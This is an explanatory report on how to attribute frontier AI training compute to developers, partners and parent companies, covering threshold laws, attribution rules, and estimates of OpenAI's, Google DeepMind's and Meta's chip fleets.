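# How to count frontier AI compute controlled through partner or subsidiary entities

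## What it means to count compute and to control it

"Compute" means both the chips that power AI systems and the arithmetic those chips perform. Companies train their largest models on tens of thousands of specialised chips running for months, and since 2023 governments have written rules that apply to a developer only once it has used a certain amount of this arithmetic. These rules are not simple to apply, because many leading developers rent chips from cloud companies, use a parent company's chips, or share a data centre with a rival.

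Suppose a law or an international agreement limits each developer's training compute. Developers A and B each own half of a joint venture, which trains a model on chips rented from a cloud company, C. Neither A nor B has trained anything under its own name, and C has supplied electricity and machines but has never seen the model. Deciding whose training run this was requires an attribution rule, which assigns compute to a party, and the choice of rule can put the same developer above or below the limit. Much of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish who owns the chips, who uses them, and who can decide what they do.

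### Why anyone counts

Training compute is counted mostly because laws use it to decide which models to regulate. Legislators want to reach the most capable models without burdening everyone else, and they want a test that a company can apply before the model exists. The total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), meets both needs tolerably well. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reasons: training compute tracks a model's performance, every developer needs it, and it is an objective number that developers can estimate beforehand and outsiders can verify afterwards. It is also expensive, so a high threshold leaves universities and small companies alone. The frontier-AI statutes of California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Under the EU AI Act,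 a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP is treated as one that may pose systemic risk unless its provider shows otherwise.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) adds that the measure is hard to evade, because a developer that cuts compute to stay under a threshold generally ends up with a weaker model. This is a good argument about that kind of evasion, but it doesn't apply to A and B, who can split the ownership of a run on paper without losing any capability.

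Heim and Koessler want to use the compute count as an initial filter, not as a measurement of danger. The filter triggers notification and testing, and the test results determine what precautions a developer must take. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, also warns that the link between capability and compute in the main training phase has weakened, because developers now gain a good deal from longer reasoning when the model answers and from data that other models generate.

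Counts of compute have other uses. US export controls apply to hardware, limiting who may buy advanced chips. Researchers count compute to see how concentrated it is. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that about 75% of the performance in its dataset is in the United States and 15% in China. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. There may also one day be agreements to limit training. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023, as Pistillo and colleagues record, that a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute could be a starting point for governing superintelligence. A cap on each developer's training cannot be enforced until the parties agree which developer each training run belongs to.

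### From chips to operations

The word "compute" covers two quantities, and confusing them is the most common mistake in the subject. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model, which Pistillo and colleagues compare to the distance a car has travelled. Compute capacity is the number and speed of the chips available at a given time. A law can regulate either one. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set thresholds for both. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and, as Heim and Koessler point out, a separate duty applied to anyone who merely possessed a large enough computing cluster.

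Chips differ so much that comparing capacity requires a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines one H100e as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the H100's rated speed. A chip rated at twice that speed counts as two H100e.

The step from capacity to training compute is a multiplication, which Erben and colleagues set out in this form:

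training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of their rated maximum speed that chips achieve in practice. It is typically between 20% and 60% for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Large training runs usually last two to four months.

Say the joint venture rents 30,000 H100e from C for 90 days and achieves 35%:

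30,000 × (1.979 × 10^15) × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

The run crosses 10^26 FLOP on its fifty-sixth day, but that date depends on the assumed utilisation. At 20% utilisation the run's total would be 0.9×10^26, and at 60% it would be 2.8×10^26. The number format matters as much. The example assumes 8-bit training throughout, but Erben and colleagues describe 16-bit as the standard for training, at least among developers who publish their methods, and chips run about half as fast with 16-bit numbers. If the venture trained in 16-bit, the same chips would perform only 0.8×10^26 FLOP over the same 90 days, and attributing the run would put nobody over 10^26, even if each partner were assigned all of it. An analyst who knows only a company's H100e can therefore be wrong by a factor of two before considering ownership.

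Training compute can also be estimated without counting chips, which provides a cross-check. For most current language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) active at each step, times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with a trillion active parameters and 27 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.6×10^26 operations to train. The chip-based method relies on C, which can log how many chips ran and for how long, while this one relies on the venture, which knows the parameter and token counts.

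### One run, five answers

Here is the venture's run under five attribution rules, in units of 10^26 FLOP, with the legal line at 1.

| Attribution rule | C | Venture | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the chips | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| User of the chips | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Controller of the venture | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1.6 | 0 or 1.6 | 0 or 3.2 |
| Shareholders in proportion | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
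| Each shareholder in full | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

The owner is whoever holds title to the chips, which here is C. This is the natural rule for studying who holds the world's hardware, and Epoch AI applies a loose version. Its *FAQ* on chip ownership explains that it assigns ownership "informally without strict legal/financial criteria" and credits rented chips to the cloud company. The *FAQ* also warns that a developer or outside investor may own part of a data centre through a joint venture or a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists to hold one project. The owner rule is close to useless for finding developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. A count by owner would show two of the world's biggest developers with almost nothing.

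The user is the party whose work runs on the chips, here the venture. The lease standard of the IFRS Foundation, which publishes international accounting rules, likewise treats a joint arrangement that rents equipment as the customer, rather than the companies behind it. Counting by user gives the right total, which is above the line, and attributes all of it to the venture. But that attribution may not be very useful, because the venture could have no staff of its own and could hand the finished model to A and B on the day training ends. And if the limit is a yearly cap for each developer, A and B can set up a second venture in the same year and get another full allowance.

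Dividing the run by shareholding also preserves the total, but it can leave every partner below the threshold. A and B would each report 0.8×10^26 FLOP, under the 10^26 threshold, even though the model is exactly as capable as if A had trained it alone. The EU's threshold is low enough that both would still exceed it. Eleven equal partners could train a model with 10^27 FLOP, ten times the 10^26 threshold, and each would report only about 0.9×10^26. Shareholding is useful for measuring how much money each partner has at stake, but it is a poor way to decide who must answer for a model.

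Companies that report greenhouse-gas emissions have dealt with shared facilities for years, and their method is a possible precedent for compute, but it can leave out rented equipment. EPA's *Determine Organizational Boundaries*, a guide from the US environmental regulator, lists three approaches: count by share of equity, by financial control or by operational control. Under the first two, equipment on an operating lease (roughly, an ordinary rental) counts as zero in a company's direct inventory. The venture rents all its chips, so a regulator who copied the equity-share approach exactly would assign A and B nothing. To give A and B 0.8 each, the share rule has to divide the operations performed rather than the assets.

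Counting the run in full for both A and B closes the gap that the share rule opens, but makes the sum twice the real total. Whether this double counting does harm depends on what the number is for. If A and B each owe a safety report on the model, the regulator gets two reports about one model and can file them together. If a treaty adds up national totals against a ceiling, the duplicate count uses up room under the ceiling even though only one run took place. Emissions accountants make a similar distinction. Open Risk Manual's *GHG Emissions Double Counting* explains that overlap may be tolerable in voluntary reporting, provided companies disclose their method, while emissions trading has to avoid it.

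Letting each company choose whether to count by control or by share is worse than applying either rule to both, because the total can be wrong even when each company follows a recognised method. Suppose A holds 51% of the venture and controls it, and B holds 49%. If A counts by control and B by share, they report 1.6 and 0.8, which together are 50% more than the real total. If A counts by share and B by control, they report 0.8 and zero, which leaves half the run uncounted.

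### What control means

In counting compute, control means the power to decide what the chips do. It is the idea closest to what a regulator cares about and the hardest to define, because laws and accounting standards differ on what counts as control. Two well-established definitions give opposite results for a company with two equal owners.

One definition of control comes from accounting. Under the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011), an investor controls a company if it has power over the company, has a stake in returns that vary with the company's performance, and can use its power to affect those returns. Where two investors must act together to direct the activities that matter, neither controls the company individually. They may have joint control, which exists under the IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 11 Joint Arrangements*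 only where decisions about those activities need the unanimous consent of the parties sharing control. So if A and B must agree on everything important, a rule that assigns the run to "the controller" would attribute its 1.6×10^26 FLOP to no one.

The other definition of control comes from US merger review. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) gives a similar example, in which corporations A and B each hold half the shares of a joint venture, V. Each of them therefore controls V, and V is included in both. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, confirms that holding 50% of the voting shares is still enough for control. Applied to compute, this definition counts the whole run for A and again for B, so the control rule and the full-count rule agree.

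If B sells A 1% of all the shares, making the split 51 to 49, and no side agreement covers who appoints directors or whose consent decisions require, A alone has control under both definitions. B's count under the merger test then drops from 1.6×10^26 to zero, even if the chips, the model and B's access to the model stay the same.

The accounting definition has a further weakness for this purpose. If A and B can each direct different activities on their own, power lies with whichever of them directs the activities that most affect the venture's returns. That is the right test for financial accounts, but a regulator worried about a dangerous model would rather know who can order a training run, which could easily be the other party.

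Control over a company is also different from control over the use of a machine, since a tenant can control how a machine is used without controlling the company that owns it. To control the use of a rented asset under the lease standard, a customer must have the right to substantially all the economic benefits of using it and the right to direct how it is used. In one IFRS Foundation example, a telecommunications company installs servers at a customer's premises but decides how they carry data and when to reconfigure them, so the supplier has control. In another, the customer has a particular server for three years and decides what to store on it and which part of the business it supports, so the customer has control. The servers are on the customer's premises in both examples, so their location doesn't determine who controls their use.

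The venture is like the customer with its own server, as long as the venture chooses what to train. Control is less clear when a cloud company offers its customers a developer's finished model. Those chips are used for inference, which means running a trained model to answer users. The developer may earn revenue from them and still lack what Epoch AI calls "operational control", because it cannot move them to research. Epoch AI thinks its choices about such chips may change its estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10–25%.

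### Chips that move

Counting is harder because compute is largely fungible, meaning that its holder can move it between users, or between training and other work. In 2026 xAI, by then part of SpaceX, agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, a direct competitor. The deal moves about 300,000 H100e from xAI to Anthropic in a count by user, but barely changes a count by owner.

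A count of capacity therefore needs a date. If C rented its 30,000 H100e to four tenants in turn over a year, for 90 days each, adding up the capacity each tenant had that year would give 120,000 H100e, four times what exists. Even on a single day, a tenant's capacity may not correspond to particular chips. Under the lease standard, a customer has no right to an identified asset if the supplier can in practice swap it for another throughout the contract and would benefit from doing so. A customer on those terms has bought an amount of computing rather than the use of particular chips. Its training compute can still be counted, because the total number of operations doesn't depend on which chips performed them.

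A compute count also needs to specify what the compute is used for, because developers use the same chips for experiments, final training runs and inference, and the mix shifts. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and development and inference in 2025, after giving research and development a larger share in 2024, most of which went to experiments rather than final training runs. A developer's capacity is therefore weak evidence about the size of any one model.

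Researchers disagree about which of this work counts as training. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long initial run, because the research linking compute to performance is based on it and because later adjustment usually adds only around 1%. A year later Erben and colleagues, Heim among them, recommended counting all computation that directly changes the parameters of the released model, but not experiments that the developer discards. If the joint venture spent 40 of its 90 days on such experiments, excluding them would leave a final run of 0.9×10^26 FLOP, which keeps A and B under the threshold even with the strictest attribution rule.

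A and B could also each train a model with 0.8×10^26 FLOP and then combine the two. If they merge the models' parameters, Erben and colleagues would add the two totals, counting the compute for any shared starting model only once. If they use the models as components of a mixture-of-experts system, in which different parts of the network handle different inputs, Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the larger total, here 0.8×10^26 FLOP. They concede that this could let developers hide FLOP. They saw no evidence in 2025 that the practice would become common, and suggest that regulators reconsider if it does.

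## OpenAI: computing power rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave

OpenAI trains and runs its models almost entirely on other companies' chips. In 2026 its main suppliers are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips. A count by user assigns this computing power to OpenAI, but OpenAI has published only part of the information needed for such a count. It also isn't obvious which company should be assigned the chips Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models to its own customers. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, which raises the question of whether it controls OpenAI.

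### Counting by user

Epoch AI's AI Chip Users explorer, launched in September 2026, estimates how much compute capacity OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) have available for research, training and inference. Epoch AI does not model utilisation, so it counts a chip that OpenAI rents even if the chip sits idle for part of the day.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which counts by owner, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI compute. OpenAI doesn't appear among the owners, but it ranks first in the count by user, with a median estimate of 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind ranks second at 1.58 million, though Epoch AI's estimates for the two are uncertain enough that the order could be reversed.

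Developers rarely disclose which chips they have. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains that the researchers therefore often have to work from electrical power or spending. For OpenAI, they can use both, and the estimates here rely on those rather than on an inventory of chips.

### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its capacity over time in units of power. It reported that its capacity tripled during 2024, from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) to 0.6 GW, and estimated that it had reached 1.9 GW by the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the 2025 figure into a number of chips in three steps.

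The first step is to decide whether the 1.9 GW measures the peak draw of the computing equipment alone, known as IT power, or the draw of whole data centres, including cooling. Epoch AI gives the IT reading a 90% probability. On the other reading, it divides the figure by between 1.1 and 1.7 to remove the overhead. It also allows for rounding and for errors in OpenAI's number, which it thinks is slightly more likely to be too low than too high. The result is a median of 1,950 megawatts (MW) of IT power, with a 90% interval from 1,441 to 2,291 MW.

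The second step is to guess which chips use that power. OpenAI's fleet in 2025 was mostly Nvidia hardware, reportedly rented on contracts of several years, so old chips stay in the fleet as new ones arrive. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, allowing half a quarter to two quarters for installation. It splits the added power among chip models according to how much electricity each model's chips draw in total. If Nvidia sold a million H100s drawing 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s drawing 1,000 watts each, H100s would get 60 of every 100 MW that OpenAI added.

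The last step is to convert watts into H100e. In Epoch AI's model, an H100 uses about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, uses about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. One megawatt supports roughly 690 H100e with H100s or 1,210 with GB200s. OpenAI's 1,950 MW would support 1.3 million H100e if it all went to H100s and 2.4 million if it all went to GB200s. Epoch AI's mix of chips gives 1.74 million, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

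### From dollars to chips

The second estimate starts from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud compute, $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Because the fleet grew all year, OpenAI was spending at a higher rate by December than the annual total implies. Epoch AI therefore estimates the year-end spending rate and divides it by the going price for an hour of chip time. This gives 1.64 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.14 to 2.41 million.

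A rough check shows that these numbers are consistent. Running 1.64 million H100e for a year takes 14.4 billion H100e-hours. An August 2025 survey by the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, which Epoch AI used to price Meta's cloud contracts, implied $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour. At those prices, OpenAI's fleet would cost $19 to $23 billion a year. That is a plausible annual rate for December if the whole year cost $16.3 billion and spending had more than doubled since 2024.

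The two medians are about 6% apart, which is good evidence that the power and spending figures describe the same fleet. Their agreement also supports reading the 1.9 GW as IT power. Epoch AI calculates that the other reading would imply just over a million H100e, around or below the bottom of the range estimated from spending.

But the closeness is probably partly luck. For the end of 2024, the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method 384,000, a gap of about a third, although the intervals overlap. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its capacity at a particular date, whereas the spending method estimates it from yearly totals. Both methods depend on general data about the chip market, and neither uses OpenAI's contracts. Most importantly, if both methods leave something out, their agreement won't reveal it.

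There is little independent evidence. Nvidia's annual report refers to an "AI research and deployment company" that accounts for a meaningful amount of its revenue through cloud providers. Epoch AI thinks this is almost certainly OpenAI, but Nvidia gave no figure. A stock-market prospectus might reveal more, but OpenAI's June 2026 filing for a listing was confidential, and the company had still not set a listing date when NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026) appeared on 5 December.

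The estimates are also nearly a year old, and OpenAI is growing quickly. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 spending. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's fleet to more than triple as a result.

The power method will also need to change, because OpenAI has signed deals for chips from AMD, Amazon and Broadcom. Epoch AI assumes that none of these chips reached significant scale in 2025. Once they do, Nvidia's sales will no longer be a good guide to which chips OpenAI's electricity powers.

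### Chips that Microsoft runs for its own customers

The main thing both estimates probably leave out is the inference Microsoft runs with OpenAI's models. When a company buys access to those models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, Microsoft supplies the chips and bills the company. In May 2026 Epoch AI suggested that counting these chips might add around 25% to OpenAI's total, and at most 50%. By September its documentation gave roughly 25% as a high estimate. An extra 25% would add about 435,000 H100e and bring OpenAI's total to 2.18 million, near the top of the interval Epoch AI gives for the total without these chips.

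There is a reasonable case for counting the Microsoft chips that run OpenAI's models. OpenAI uses part of its own fleet for inference because inference earns money, and until 2026 Microsoft's chips earned it money in the same way. Leaving them out also understates how much of the world's hardware runs OpenAI's models. Someone studying electricity demand from chatbots, or how widely one developer's models have spread, would want them included.

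One argument against counting this capacity as OpenAI's is that OpenAI didn't pay for it, and before 2026 booked only 20% of the revenue from the products that ran on it. Epoch AI thinks this share was probably well below the margin OpenAI earned on its own inference. OpenAI also lacks operational control over the chips. It could move 100,000 H100e from ChatGPT to an experiment if it accepted slower service, but it couldn't take them from Azure's customers.

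Operational control seems decisive for judging how much a developer could train, and here Microsoft has it. Revenue is a poor substitute. In April 2026, the two companies agreed that Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. Under a revenue test, OpenAI's total might have fallen by several hundred thousand H100e that day, even though the chips were still doing the same work.

Epoch AI excludes the chips from OpenAI's total but includes equivalent chips in Anthropic's, which pays for the compute and books the whole sale as its own revenue. This follows each company's accounts but makes the two totals less comparable than they look. Listing inference hosted by cloud partners separately would make them comparable, and Epoch AI says it may do so.

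### How much of the fleet trains models

Half of the compute that OpenAI directed in 2025, roughly 900,000 H100e, went to research and development, according to Epoch AI.

Final training runs take a much smaller share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that about $500 million of this went to the final runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. The other 90% paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, and basic research. The estimate covers one company in one year, and the share could easily have changed since.

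To see how loose a guide capacity is, take the 900,000 H100e and run them for 90 days at 35% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic:

900,000 × (1.979 × 10^15) × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 4.8 × 10^27 FLOP

The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's research chips could have done nearly ten such runs in the 90 days. If only a tenth of that computing went to final training runs, as in 2024, those runs would have used about 4.8×10^26 FLOP in total, possibly spread over several models.

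On the same assumptions, the entire fleet would pass the 10^26 FLOP threshold used in California and New York in under a day. A capacity estimate is therefore enough to show that OpenAI can train models above the threshold, but not which of its models are above it. The estimate is an upper bound on the fleet's training compute over a given period, and the true figure may be twenty times lower.

H100e compares chips by arithmetic speed, but inference also depends on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an index from November 2026 that accounts for both. That index may be better than H100e for measuring the half of OpenAI's fleet that serves users.

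### Does Microsoft control OpenAI?

If Microsoft controlled OpenAI, a rule that counts a company together with the businesses it controls would add OpenAI's compute to Microsoft's. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent over a year examining whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI, out of concern for competition rather than AI safety. It opened its inquiry in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days with Microsoft's support.

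UK merger law recognises three levels of control. The lowest is material influence over a company's policy, meaning its strategy and its behaviour in the market. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy, and the highest is a controlling interest. The CMA concluded in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, which Microsoft accepted, but had not since gained de facto control.

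Microsoft's ownership and board rights were evidence against its controlling OpenAI. It had invested over $13 billion, more than anyone else, but it could not appoint a director and had little beyond the usual protections for a financial investor. It learned of Altman's dismissal less than an hour before the public announcement. The CMA judged that Microsoft was influential in the events that followed but didn't drive them.

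Microsoft's supply of compute was the stronger argument that it controlled OpenAI. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier for years while OpenAI's needs grew rapidly. The CMA found that this let Microsoft put significant pressure on OpenAI, and that it had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies on other clouds. The CMA removed much of the supporting detail from the published decision at the companies' request, so outsiders can't easily judge how close the case was.

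In January 2025, while the CMA's inquiry was still running, Microsoft gave up exclusivity over new capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal. It also allowed OpenAI to build additional capacity with others, mainly for research and training. These changes allowed for Stargate, a joint venture to build data centres for OpenAI. The CMA still thought that Microsoft could use compute to exert "a high degree of influence", but decided that this fell short of control, giving particular weight to OpenAI's reduced reliance on Microsoft.

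The CMA treated Google's partnership with Anthropic differently. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA found no material influence and focused on the non-exclusive terms of the compute and distribution agreements. Evidently, a chip supplier gains much more power over a developer that cannot buy chips elsewhere.

Microsoft's total would include OpenAI's whole fleet under a rule based on material influence, but none of it under a rule based on de facto control. If the fleet were divided by shareholding, Microsoft's 27% stake would add about 470,000 H100e to its total.

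The CMA was examining control over a company's commercial policy, but its decision also includes evidence about who decides how the chips are used. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decides which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research and training, safety work and commercial products. In its own summary of the partnership, the CMA also describes OpenAI as responsible for choosing its models and research.

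OpenAI later complained to the CMA about Microsoft's leverage over five critical inputs, which is a reason to treat its early account of its independence with some caution. But on the published evidence, Microsoft could limit how much computing OpenAI got but could not choose what OpenAI trained, which supports counting the rented computing power as OpenAI's.

### What the US study adds

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. FTC staff used the agency's power to demand internal documents, which run up to September 2024. They combined or anonymised confidential details, made no finding on whether anyone had broken the law, and warned that not every term described applies to every partnership.

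The staff found that the cloud companies had received substantial equity and revenue-sharing rights, along with varying rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large portion of the investment they received on the investor's own cloud, which the staff call "circular spending". The staff also worried that contractual commitments and technical barriers could make it hard for a developer to move to another supplier.

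These terms complicate any estimate based on spending. The FTC staff also found that the partnerships gave developers discounts on computing, to varying degrees. If OpenAI paid less than an analyst assumes, it rented more chips than the analyst estimates. A missed discount of 20%, for instance, would mean the true fleet is 25% larger than the estimate. For 2025, the spending estimate closely matches the one from the power method, which suggests that no error of that size went uncorrected. But an analyst can't make this check for a developer that discloses only its spending.

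### What the contracts now allow

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement again in October 2025 and April 2026. The table lists the terms that affect who supplies and directs the compute. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

| Term | Before January 2025 | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
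| Supply of new capacity to OpenAI | Microsoft only | Microsoft has first refusal, with exceptions | No right of first refusal; OpenAI commits to $250 billion more of Azure | Microsoft is "primary cloud partner" |
| Where OpenAI may sell API access to its models | Azure only | Azure only | Azure only until AGI, except for US national security customers | Any cloud |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive, AGI excluded | Exclusive, AGI excluded | Exclusive until AGI; extended to 2032, later models included | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
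| Microsoft pays OpenAI a share of revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compute threshold on Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology | None announced | None announced | Yes, size undisclosed | Not mentioned |

The last row is unusual because it is a compute limit in a private contract. Microsoft (2025) said the October agreement allowed it to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI had declared AGI, those models would be "subject to compute thresholds" well above the scale of current systems.

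Microsoft didn't publish the thresholds' values or units. It compared them with "the size of systems used to train leading models", which could mean training compute or compute capacity. A cap on capacity would slow Microsoft down without limiting the total compute it could use to train a model, because a smaller cluster can do the same training by running for longer.

Attributing compute is also a problem here, as it was for A and B in their joint venture. Microsoft could train a model with a partner, on the partner's chips, using technology licensed from OpenAI. The announcement does not specify whether all of that compute would count towards Microsoft's threshold.

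The April 2026 amendment further loosened OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft. OpenAI had planned to buy 2 GW of capacity in Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, and Amazon had planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. The 2 GW is slightly more than all the power OpenAI reported for the end of 2025. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), which analyses the company for its customers, Microsoft hinted at a dispute over the deal but took no legal action.

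Under the new terms (Microsoft, 2026), OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud, although they still normally appear on Azure first. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, now up to a cap. The CMA had already rejected the claim that Microsoft controls OpenAI, and that claim is now weaker because two of the main sources of influence the CMA identified, exclusive supply of compute and an exclusive licence, have largely gone.

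OpenAI still depends on Microsoft. In March 2026 it told prospective investors that Microsoft provided "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", according to a CNBC report cited in Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business*. A spokesperson called this a standard disclosure. Microsoft also remains a major shareholder.

It is unclear whether the compute threshold still applies. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged. The April announcement makes OpenAI's payments "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) and Directions on Microsoft both take this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. But that wording concerns payments, and Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention the threshold. If the threshold remains in force and the procedure for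 declaring AGI has been dropped, the published terms no longer specify when the limit would end.

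## Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs: AI labs inside larger companies

The parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs own most of the chips the labs use, so there is little doubt about who controls them. But neither parent publishes how many chips its lab gets. Outsiders can estimate OpenAI's compute from what it pays and how much power it reports, because it rents nearly all its chips. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs get no bills from an outside supplier that could be used for a similar estimate.

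The five companies that own most of the world's AI compute increased their combined share from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter and Meta about a tenth. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists three main uses for these companies' chips: renting them to cloud customers, supplying an internal AI lab, and running products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI doesn't know which use is largest.

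### DeepMind's share of Google's chips

Epoch AI starts with the chips Google owns, then counts only those that do DeepMind's work, including running its Gemini models for users. Google designs AI chips called tensor processing units (TPUs).

| Quantity, end of 2025 | Median | 90% interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips Google owns | 1.23 million H100e | 0.95–1.58 million | Estimate from chip sales |
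| TPUs Google owns | 3.73 million H100e | 3.07–4.55 million | Estimate from chip sales |
| All chips Google owns | 4.98 million H100e | 4.25–5.85 million | Sum |
| Share in operation | 69% | 55–88% | Assumed installation delay |
| Chips in operation | 3.42 million H100e | 2.62–4.55 million | Product |
| Share serving Google Cloud | 50% | 45–55% | Alphabet's statement |
| DeepMind's share of the cloud half | 35% | 20–61% | Guess from indirect evidence |
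| DeepMind's share of the other half | 57% | 40–81% | Guess from indirect evidence |
| DeepMind's compute | 1.58 million H100e | 1.01–2.55 million | Result |

The last step is:

3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.57 million H100e

The figure differs slightly from 1.58 million because Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with different inputs and reports the median of each quantity separately.

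Epoch AI assumes an installation delay of half a quarter to two quarters for Google's chips, the same range it uses for OpenAI's. Google's fleet more than tripled in 2025, so even a short delay leaves a large part of it uninstalled. The chips Google owned but wasn't yet running come to about 1.56 million H100e, almost the same as DeepMind's estimated total. Evidence on the delay is thin. Epoch AI's main reference is CoreWeave, which reported an installation time of about three months and later said it had cut this to weeks.

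Alphabet, Google's parent company, has disclosed only one of these inputs, the cloud share. On the *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi said just over half of Alphabet's machine-learning compute would go to the cloud business in 2026. She has put the 2025 share at around half. It isn't clear whether she was measuring chips, dollars or electricity.

Subtracting the cloud half and counting the rest as DeepMind's would be wrong, because DeepMind's work is in both halves. Google Cloud sells businesses access to Gemini and also rents chips to outsiders such as Anthropic. The other half includes DeepMind's research and the Gemini chatbot, but also advertising, maps and self-driving cars.

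Epoch AI estimates how much of the cloud half, roughly 1.6 to 2 million H100e, served Gemini's business customers by comparing Google with its rivals. Google probably sold less AI to businesses in 2025 than either Anthropic or OpenAI did, and Anthropic's inference for all its customers probably took less than a million H100e. Gemini's business customers therefore probably used less than a million too.

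One clue to how Google uses the non-cloud half is the $16.76 billion that Alphabet reported spending on "Alphabet-level activities" in 2025. This went mainly on shared AI research, along with some legal, staffing and charitable costs. DeepMind probably pays less than a dollar per H100e-hour, because it mostly uses TPUs and pays no cloud company's profit margin. If about half the money went on compute, DeepMind had around a million H100e for research and development alone. Separately, SemiAnalysis estimates that about 40% of all Google's compute went to DeepMind's training. That would be four-fifths of the non-cloud half, leaving very little for the Gemini chatbot, search and advertising together.

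Both clues suggest a figure above the 57% in the table. However, Google's advertising business is about as large as Meta's and also needs a lot of chips. A figure somewhat above 57% seems more likely than one below it, but neither clue is strong.

DeepMind's estimated total depends much less on the disclosed cloud share than on the two guessed shares. Moving the cloud share from 45% to 55% changes the total by about 75,000 H100e, while moving either guessed share across its interval changes it by about 700,000. Outsiders could estimate the total much more precisely if Alphabet published how much of its compute runs or develops Gemini.

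### Meta's lab and its rented chips

Meta owned about 2.31 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly four-fifths from Nvidia and the rest from AMD. This total excludes its relatively few custom chips. After the same kind of allowance for installation, Epoch AI estimates that 1.72 million H100e were in operation.

Meta had no cloud customers at the time, so the only split to estimate is between the lab and Meta's core social media and advertising business. Epoch AI estimates the lab's share of compute at 52%, with a 90% interval from 33% to 81%. Its median estimate for the lab is about 892,000 H100e.

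Meta also rents chips. It signed contracts in 2025 with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius, another cloud company, but most of that capacity probably wasn't running by December. CoreWeave's accounts for early 2026 imply that Meta was then paying it at most $800 million a year, about a third of the contract's eventual rate. Epoch AI allows a 25% chance that Meta was renting nothing at the end of 2025. Its median is $1.06 billion a year at $1.34 per H100e-hour:

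$1.06 billion ÷ ($1.34 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 90,000 H100e

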